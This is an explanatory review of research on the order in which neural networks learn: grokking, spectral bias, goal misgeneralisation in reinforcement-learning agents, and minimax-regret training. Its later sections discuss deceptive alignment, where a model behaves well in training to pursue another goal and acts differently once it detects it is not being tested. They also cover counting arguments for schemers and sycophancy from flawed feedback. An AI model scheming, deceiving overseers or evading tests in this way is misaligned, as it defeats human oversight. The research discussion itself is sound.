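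Grokking seems to reverse the usual order, because the network learns a table of answers before the much shorter rule for addition. But a short rule can be hard to find. In modular addition, one of the two numbers alone gives no information about the answer, so the network has no simpler partial rule to learn first, though it can build up a table one example at a time.

One explanation for the later switch from memorising to generalising is that the general solution forms slowly but produces the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually favours it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) notes that this implies a critical dataset size, below which networks memorise and never generalise. The compression account leads to a similar conclusion, because a table of memorised examples grows with the dataset while a general rule stays the same size. In another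 explanation, which doesn't require weight decay, the network first fits the training data with almost fixed features (the kernel regime) and learns useful features only later.

The change inside the network is more gradual than the jump in accuracy. In modular addition, networks replace their memorised table with features made of sine and cosine waves, which begin to form before accuracy on new examples improves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that measures with a threshold, such as accuracy, can make gradual progress look sudden.

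In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether grokking happens because memorising is faster. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number p, using half of all pairs. For p = 113, that gives 6,328 training examples, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to memorise. The models could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising should become possible at around 55,000 weights. Models with well over the necessary capacity still learned the general rule without memorising first, so grokking did not begin as soon as models were large enough to memorise.

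The researchers measured memorising speed separately by training the same models on random labels. The number of passes through the data was roughly

12 · exp(11.1 · f)

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. A model that needs half its capacity would take about 3,100 passes, while one five times as large would take only 37. Larger models also learned the general rule faster, but that time fell less steeply. Beyond a certain size, memorising was therefore the faster of the two.

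Across ten primes, this crossover size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began in every run, but grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye also predicted that no model would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They still found some cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The method needs recalibrating for each training setup, and the results for different depths and starting weights were inconclusive.

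Small and large models learned the same general rule, but the small ones learned it without delay, while the large ones memorised the training data first. Grokking therefore contradicts the claim that networks always learn the solution with the shortest description first. It is compatible with the claim that they learn the most accessible solution first, because which solution is most accessible depends on the network.

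Spectral bias can cause grokking. In *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024) trained a network on sin(6x) using 65 points, many of them chosen where sin(x) or sin(3x) nearly equals sin(6x). The network first learned something like sin(x), which lowered the training loss but raised the test loss. It learned sin(6x) only later. This delay did not occur with 65 evenly spaced points or with 1,000 points. The network learned low frequencies first in every case, but the uneven sample contained a low-frequency component that sin(6x) lacks.

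Reversing the usual learning order also produced grokking. In the same 2024 paper, a network with starting weights eight times their normal size learned high frequencies first on handwritten digits, and its test accuracy lagged far behind its training accuracy. With normal starting weights, the two rose together. Grokking alone is therefore not evidence for or against spectral bias.

It is still a clear case of a later solution replacing the first. A proxy may be harder to replace than a memorised table. Weight decay favours a general rule over a table because the rule needs smaller weights, but a simple proxy may need smaller weights than the intended feature.

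### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Networks may learn simple patterns first because those patterns are more common in the data, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2019 sine-wave experiments by Rahaman and colleagues, every wave contributed to every training point, yet the network learned the slow waves first. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues used easy and hard features that occurred equally often, and the network still learned the easy one much sooner, so the difference must have come from their difficulty.

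But how often a task occurs also matters when difficulty is equal. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) introduced a mixture of parity tasks, in which a network must determine whether a certain set of inputs contains an odd number of ones. The tasks were typically the same size but occurred at different rates. According to *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), when the network learned each task depended on how often that task occurred.

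In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. They gave 100 random words a hidden order and mixed ordinary training text with examples that each compared two of the words. The task was the same in every run, but its frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Models learned the task sooner when it was more frequent, and only the larger models learned it when it was rare.

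When examples came in bursts, longer gaps between bursts led to a higher loss, even though the total number of examples stayed the same. In smaller models, training on other text during the gaps tended to undo what they had learned from the last burst. A pattern's overall frequency is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn it.

Huang and colleagues combine frequency and simplicity in a single quantity, which they call utility:

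utility = (frequency of the task) · (strength of the feature)

A feature is strong if it accounts for much of what the task requires, and a complex task depends on many weaker features. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the task's share of the data. Suppose one task makes up 50 per cent of the data and another makes up 5 per cent. The main feature of the rare task has strength 1, so its utility is 0.05. The fifth feature of the common task has strength 1/25, so its utility is 0.02. The team proved for a simple linear model that a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility, and they expect networks to learn features roughly in order from highest utility to lowest.

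The experiments do not fully separate the effects of frequency and complexity. The language-model experiments varied only frequency. In the simulations that varied complexity, the most frequent task was also the simplest, so the network should learn it first under either explanation.

A better test would make some complex tasks common and some simple ones rare. Parity tasks suit this because each can use its own inputs, so a complex pattern can be more common than a simple one, which isn't possible with phrases in text. With 50 inputs, the conjecture by Abbe and colleagues suggests that a two-input parity needs on the order of 50 examples and a three-input parity about 2,500. The table shows when each should be learned if the simpler task makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, ignoring constants and any interference between tasks.

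| Share of three-input task | Total examples until two-input task is learned | Total examples until three-input task is learned | Learned first if only frequency matters | Learned first if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 2,500,000 | Neither | Two-input |
| 1% | 50,000 | 250,000 | Three-input | Two-input |
| 10% | 50,000 | 25,000 | Three-input | Three-input |

The middle row is decisive because the two explanations predict opposite orders there. The frequency at which the order reverses would also show how much extra exposure offsets a given increase in complexity.

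In 2021, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs fitted label noise most readily when it varied along broad image patterns. To find out why, researchers could train the same networks on artificial images dominated by fine patterns. If the networks then fitted noise along fine patterns more readily, the original result would come largely from the data. If they still fitted noise along broad patterns more readily, it would come from the network or its training.

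## Whether goals learned early persist in reinforcement-learning agents

Relying on a proxy makes a classifier mislabel some examples, but it can make an agent pursue the wrong goal competently. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and sometimes receives a reward. The network chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and training makes actions that led to reward more likely. The reward depends on what the agent did, so two goals that lead to the same actions earn the same reward.

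### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

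An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, a small difference that could come from better dodging of hazards. For their own comparison, Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their trained agent missed the real coin less often than an agent would miss the invisible one, so the coin seems to have had some influence on it.

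These tests used agents that had already been trained, so they don't show which goal the agents learned first. They also couldn't show whether an early goal persists when pursuing it reduces reward, because running to the end never reduced the agent's reward in training.

### An early goal that training replaces

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent's policy throughout training. The agent is a mouse that moves around an empty 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Each step after the first multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.98, the reward is 0.83 after 10 steps and 0.68 after 20. The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

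With α = 0.6, the agent typically passed through three policies, with long plateaus between rapid changes.

| Policy | What the mouse does | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

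The up-or-left policy ignores the grid but always brings the mouse to the corner eventually. The corner policy wastes fewer moves because the mouse no longer bumps into the walls. Only the cheese policy earns the full reward in every episode.

The complexity score is the local learning coefficient. A low score means that a large volume of nearby weight values would perform almost as well, so the weights don't need to be very precise. The averages come from 25 runs at the settings that most often produced all three policies. The scores for the two later policies varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 47 and 85.

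Elliott and colleagues derived the order from a theory of an idealised Bayesian learner. Regret, G, is the average reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. After n episodes, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

n · G + λ · log n

where λ is the complexity score. Since n grows faster than log n, a simple policy with higher regret can win at first but must eventually lose. The switch comes when n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. With the scores in the table and a regret gap of 0.05 between the corner and cheese policies, that happens after about 43,000 episodes. If cheese away from the corner were ten times rarer, the gap would be 0.005 and the switch would come after about 536,000.

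Real training uses gradient descent rather than this learner, and the researchers describe the relation between the two as an open problem. The calculation therefore explains the direction of the changes but does not predict when they will happen.

The sequence also depended on the settings. The team tried twelve combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 runs of each. The up-or-left policy appeared very early in all of them, but with γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents went directly from up-or-left to the cheese policy. When α is 1, the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, so going to the corner has no special advantage. The agent learned to go to the corner first because doing so was simple and the cheese was often there.

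Elliott and colleagues argue that a later policy can be qualitatively different from earlier ones, rather than a refinement of them as is commonly assumed. They also argue that an agent whose training stops too early may have a goal its designers did not intend. In the run they illustrate, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced an agent that goes to the corner. Still, the corner policy already responds somewhat to the cheese, so the last change may be partly a refinement. The experiment also tracked behaviour, which cannot show whether the network kept corner-seeking machinery that no longer affected its moves.

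### Values that outlast their reward

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines agents whose goal changes partway through training. The agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object in each maze that had a colour and a shape, such as a blue diamond. After 3 million steps, the researchers either stopped training or continued for another 3 million steps with a different object, which gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

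The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agent had never seen, with 100 mazes per pair. The agents had never had to choose between objects in training, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers fitted a single score per object to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

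An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the agents trained in two stages, features that appeared only in the first goal had much higher scores at the end than in comparable agents never trained on them.

When an agent was trained on one goal and then on another that shared a feature with it, the second stage strengthened the shared feature and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Similarly, when a classifier learns a proxy early, the training signal for the intended feature becomes weaker.

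A simplified version of the paper's mathematical model shows how both effects arise. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, all features are equally easy to learn, and training raises the goal object's value to 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
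| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only 1 more, which is split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although it trained on crosses last. In the fourth row, the training order is reversed, and the agent ends up valuing crosses more. Order makes no difference in this model when the goals have nothing in common, and the real agents showed no strong order effects in that case either.

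We can compare versions of the full model that use different parts of an agent's history to see how much the first stage matters overall. The researchers fitted these versions to 298 agents, including some that had trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze.

| Training history used | Preferred object predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 87.7 |
| Both stages, ignoring order | 87.1 |
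| Last stage only | 77.3 |

Leaving out the first stage lowers the score by about ten percentage points, even though some of the agents had only one stage. Leaving out the order lowers it by less than one percentage point. What an agent trained on therefore matters much more than the order, except for certain pairs of goals that share a feature. The evidence comes from one kind of network and one training algorithm, with one random seed for each agent. Some features were also much easier to learn than others. Shapes usually mattered more than colours, and the cross mattered most.

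### Why one goal disappeared and the other stayed

The agents in the two studies faced different incentives, which may explain why the results seem to disagree. The mouse that headed for the corner lost reward whenever the cheese was elsewhere, and each such episode pushed its policy away from the corner. In the basic two-stage experiment, the second-stage mazes contained no objects from the first stage, so an agent that still valued blue diamonds lost no reward as a result.

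On this reading, an early goal fades if pursuing it reduces the agent's reward in later training, and persists if it doesn't. The model in the sequential study fits this explanation. If a maze contains an unrewarded object that the agent sometimes chooses, training lowers the value of that object's features. A direct test would be to train agents on blue diamonds, then on red crosses with blue diamonds left in the maze as decoys. The agents' preference for diamonds should fade much more than it does without the decoys.

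This would also explain CoinRun. Running to the end cost the agent nothing in training, whichever goal it learned first.

### How often must the goals differ?

An agent may keep a proxy goal that only rarely loses it reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies the share of distinguishing levels, in which an agent that pursues the proxy goal can lose reward, to measure how rare they must be for that goal to survive. These levels correspond to minority examples in classification.

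| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that gave the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cheese, usually in a corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Reach cheese, usually on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |

These figures are for ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that a 2 per cent share was enough, but they did not try smaller ones. The variety of the levels may matter as well as their number. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

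No single threshold fits every task, but the failures have a simple cause. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing. Failing completely on those levels lowers a policy's average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce such a policy. The paper proves a general version of this argument. In the dish task, training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust, so it is a poor substitute for adding distinguishing levels.

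Minimax-regret training changes the mixture of levels instead. An adversary looks for levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent heads for the corner, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until that policy stops earning reward. The paper proves that an agent within a small margin ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels.

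Practical methods only partly achieve this guarantee. One method stores and replays levels with high estimated regret. Another also makes small changes to the stored levels. In the corner task, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. When the researchers calculated the exact regret, the method that edits levels worked in all three tasks, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

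Without an exact calculation, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts. In the key-and-chest task, agents rarely happened to do well on distinguishing levels, so the estimates of their regret were too low, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. Replay also fails if distinguishing levels never appear, although training with edits that could create such levels succeeded on the corner task even then. Designers don't need to know the proxy in advance, but they need a reward that stays correct on unusual levels.

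### Deceptive alignment and path dependence

Researchers have also used learning order to forecast the goals of much more capable systems. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that the default outcome of machine learning is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later.

In the talk, Hubinger made the case separately under two assumptions about training. If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on the same simple solution, whatever they learned early on, whereas if it is high, the outcome depends on the course training takes. Hubinger thought low path dependence slightly more likely but took both seriously.

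Learning order matters most in the high-dependence case. A model first learns rough proxies for what its designers want. Further training improves both those proxies and the model's understanding of the world. Improvements to the proxies bring diminishing gains, so the model is likely to understand the training process before its proxies are perfect. At that point it knows more about what the designers want than its own goals reflect. Training can close this gap by making the model pursue what it understands the designers to want, or it can produce a model that keeps its own goal and acts on the designers' wishes only to get through training.

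The experiments support the premise that simple proxies appear early, as they did in the cheese task. They also show that an early value can persist when it does not reduce reward. Their evidence on path dependence is mixed. Order could reverse a preference in the sequential study, but it added little to the predictions overall. In the cheese task, agents reached the same final policy with or without the corner stage.

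The evidence that Hubinger cites for low path dependence also has limits. One example is grokking on an arithmetic task where each problem has only one correct answer, whereas several goals may earn full reward throughout an agent's training. In the talk, Hubinger also relies on the similarity between trained networks and randomly sampled ones, which Peleg and Hein's 2024 experiments put in doubt for small training sets.

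None of these experiments tests the crucial step, in which a model understands its training before its goals are right. The maze agents did not need to represent the training process. Minimax-regret training would not show whether this happens either, because a deceptive model would earn full reward on every level the adversary could build and misbehave only in a situation that training could not reproduce.

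### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting deception doesn't depend on the order of learning. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, but few goals match the intended one. By this reasoning, training would be more likely to produce a deceptive model, or schemer, than a model with the intended goal.

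Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that such arguments would also prove that neural networks never generalise. For example, nearly all the functions that fit 992 examples of four-digit addition give wrong answers on other sums, yet networks trained on those examples do generalise. Ordinary training doesn't arrive at networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else, although researchers have found such networks by rewarding failure on new examples.

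This defeats a counting argument that treats every function as equally likely. Commenters on the essay replied that simple goals should count for more, because more settings of a network's weights produce them. Random-sampling experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues support that correction, which also explains why networks generalise. But the corrected argument no longer automatically favours schemers. Its conclusion depends on whether the simplest goal that fits the training is the intended one, and in the original CoinRun levels it evidently was not. Once 2 per cent of levels had the coin elsewhere, the agent learned to seek coins, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

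Belrose and Pope also cite spectral bias as one of several reasons for putting the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They argue that a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested, and that a bias towards low-frequency functions should make this harder to learn.

The premise is well supported, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Networks learn sharp changes when these reduce the loss, as image classifiers do between classes. Pretraining could also make such a change easy to learn if the model already represents "this is a test" along a single direction. None of the spectral-bias experiments measured frequency in that kind of representation, so they give little guidance on how likely scheming is.

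### Imperfect feedback and the simpler fit

A bias toward simplicity may also help a pretrained language model correct mistakes in its feedback, a conjecture discussed in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). If the model already has a strong concept of honesty, for example, "be honest" could be a simpler fit to flawed ratings than a rule that reproduces every flaw. In support, the paper cites spectral bias, the early learning of linear rules, and a 2023 study in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors. Strong models recovered the right answers more reliably if they had first trained on related material without labels.

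The label-noise experiments on digits support the conjecture for scattered errors, but not for errors that follow a simple rule. Harris and colleagues make this exception themselves, citing sycophancy, or agreeing with the user. Elliott and colleagues give another example, in which a model of human ratings may learn that longer answers are better. Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, since it can make both the flawed rule and the intended one easy to learn.

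Harris and colleagues tested a proposed remedy, which is to tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is. Their experiments do not test the conjecture directly, but one shows how readily a model can adopt a consistent flaw. The team trained an eight-billion-weight language model on political answers written from progressive or conservative viewpoints. Ordinary training reduced the share of test pairs in which the model was even-handed from 82.0 to 49.8 per cent. When the team instead labelled each training answer with its viewpoint and asked for an unbiased answer in the test, the share was 64.8 per cent. Every training answer had a slant, so even-handedness was never the simplest fit to the data. A fairer test of the conjecture would mix good feedback with flawed feedback and vary how simple the flaw is.
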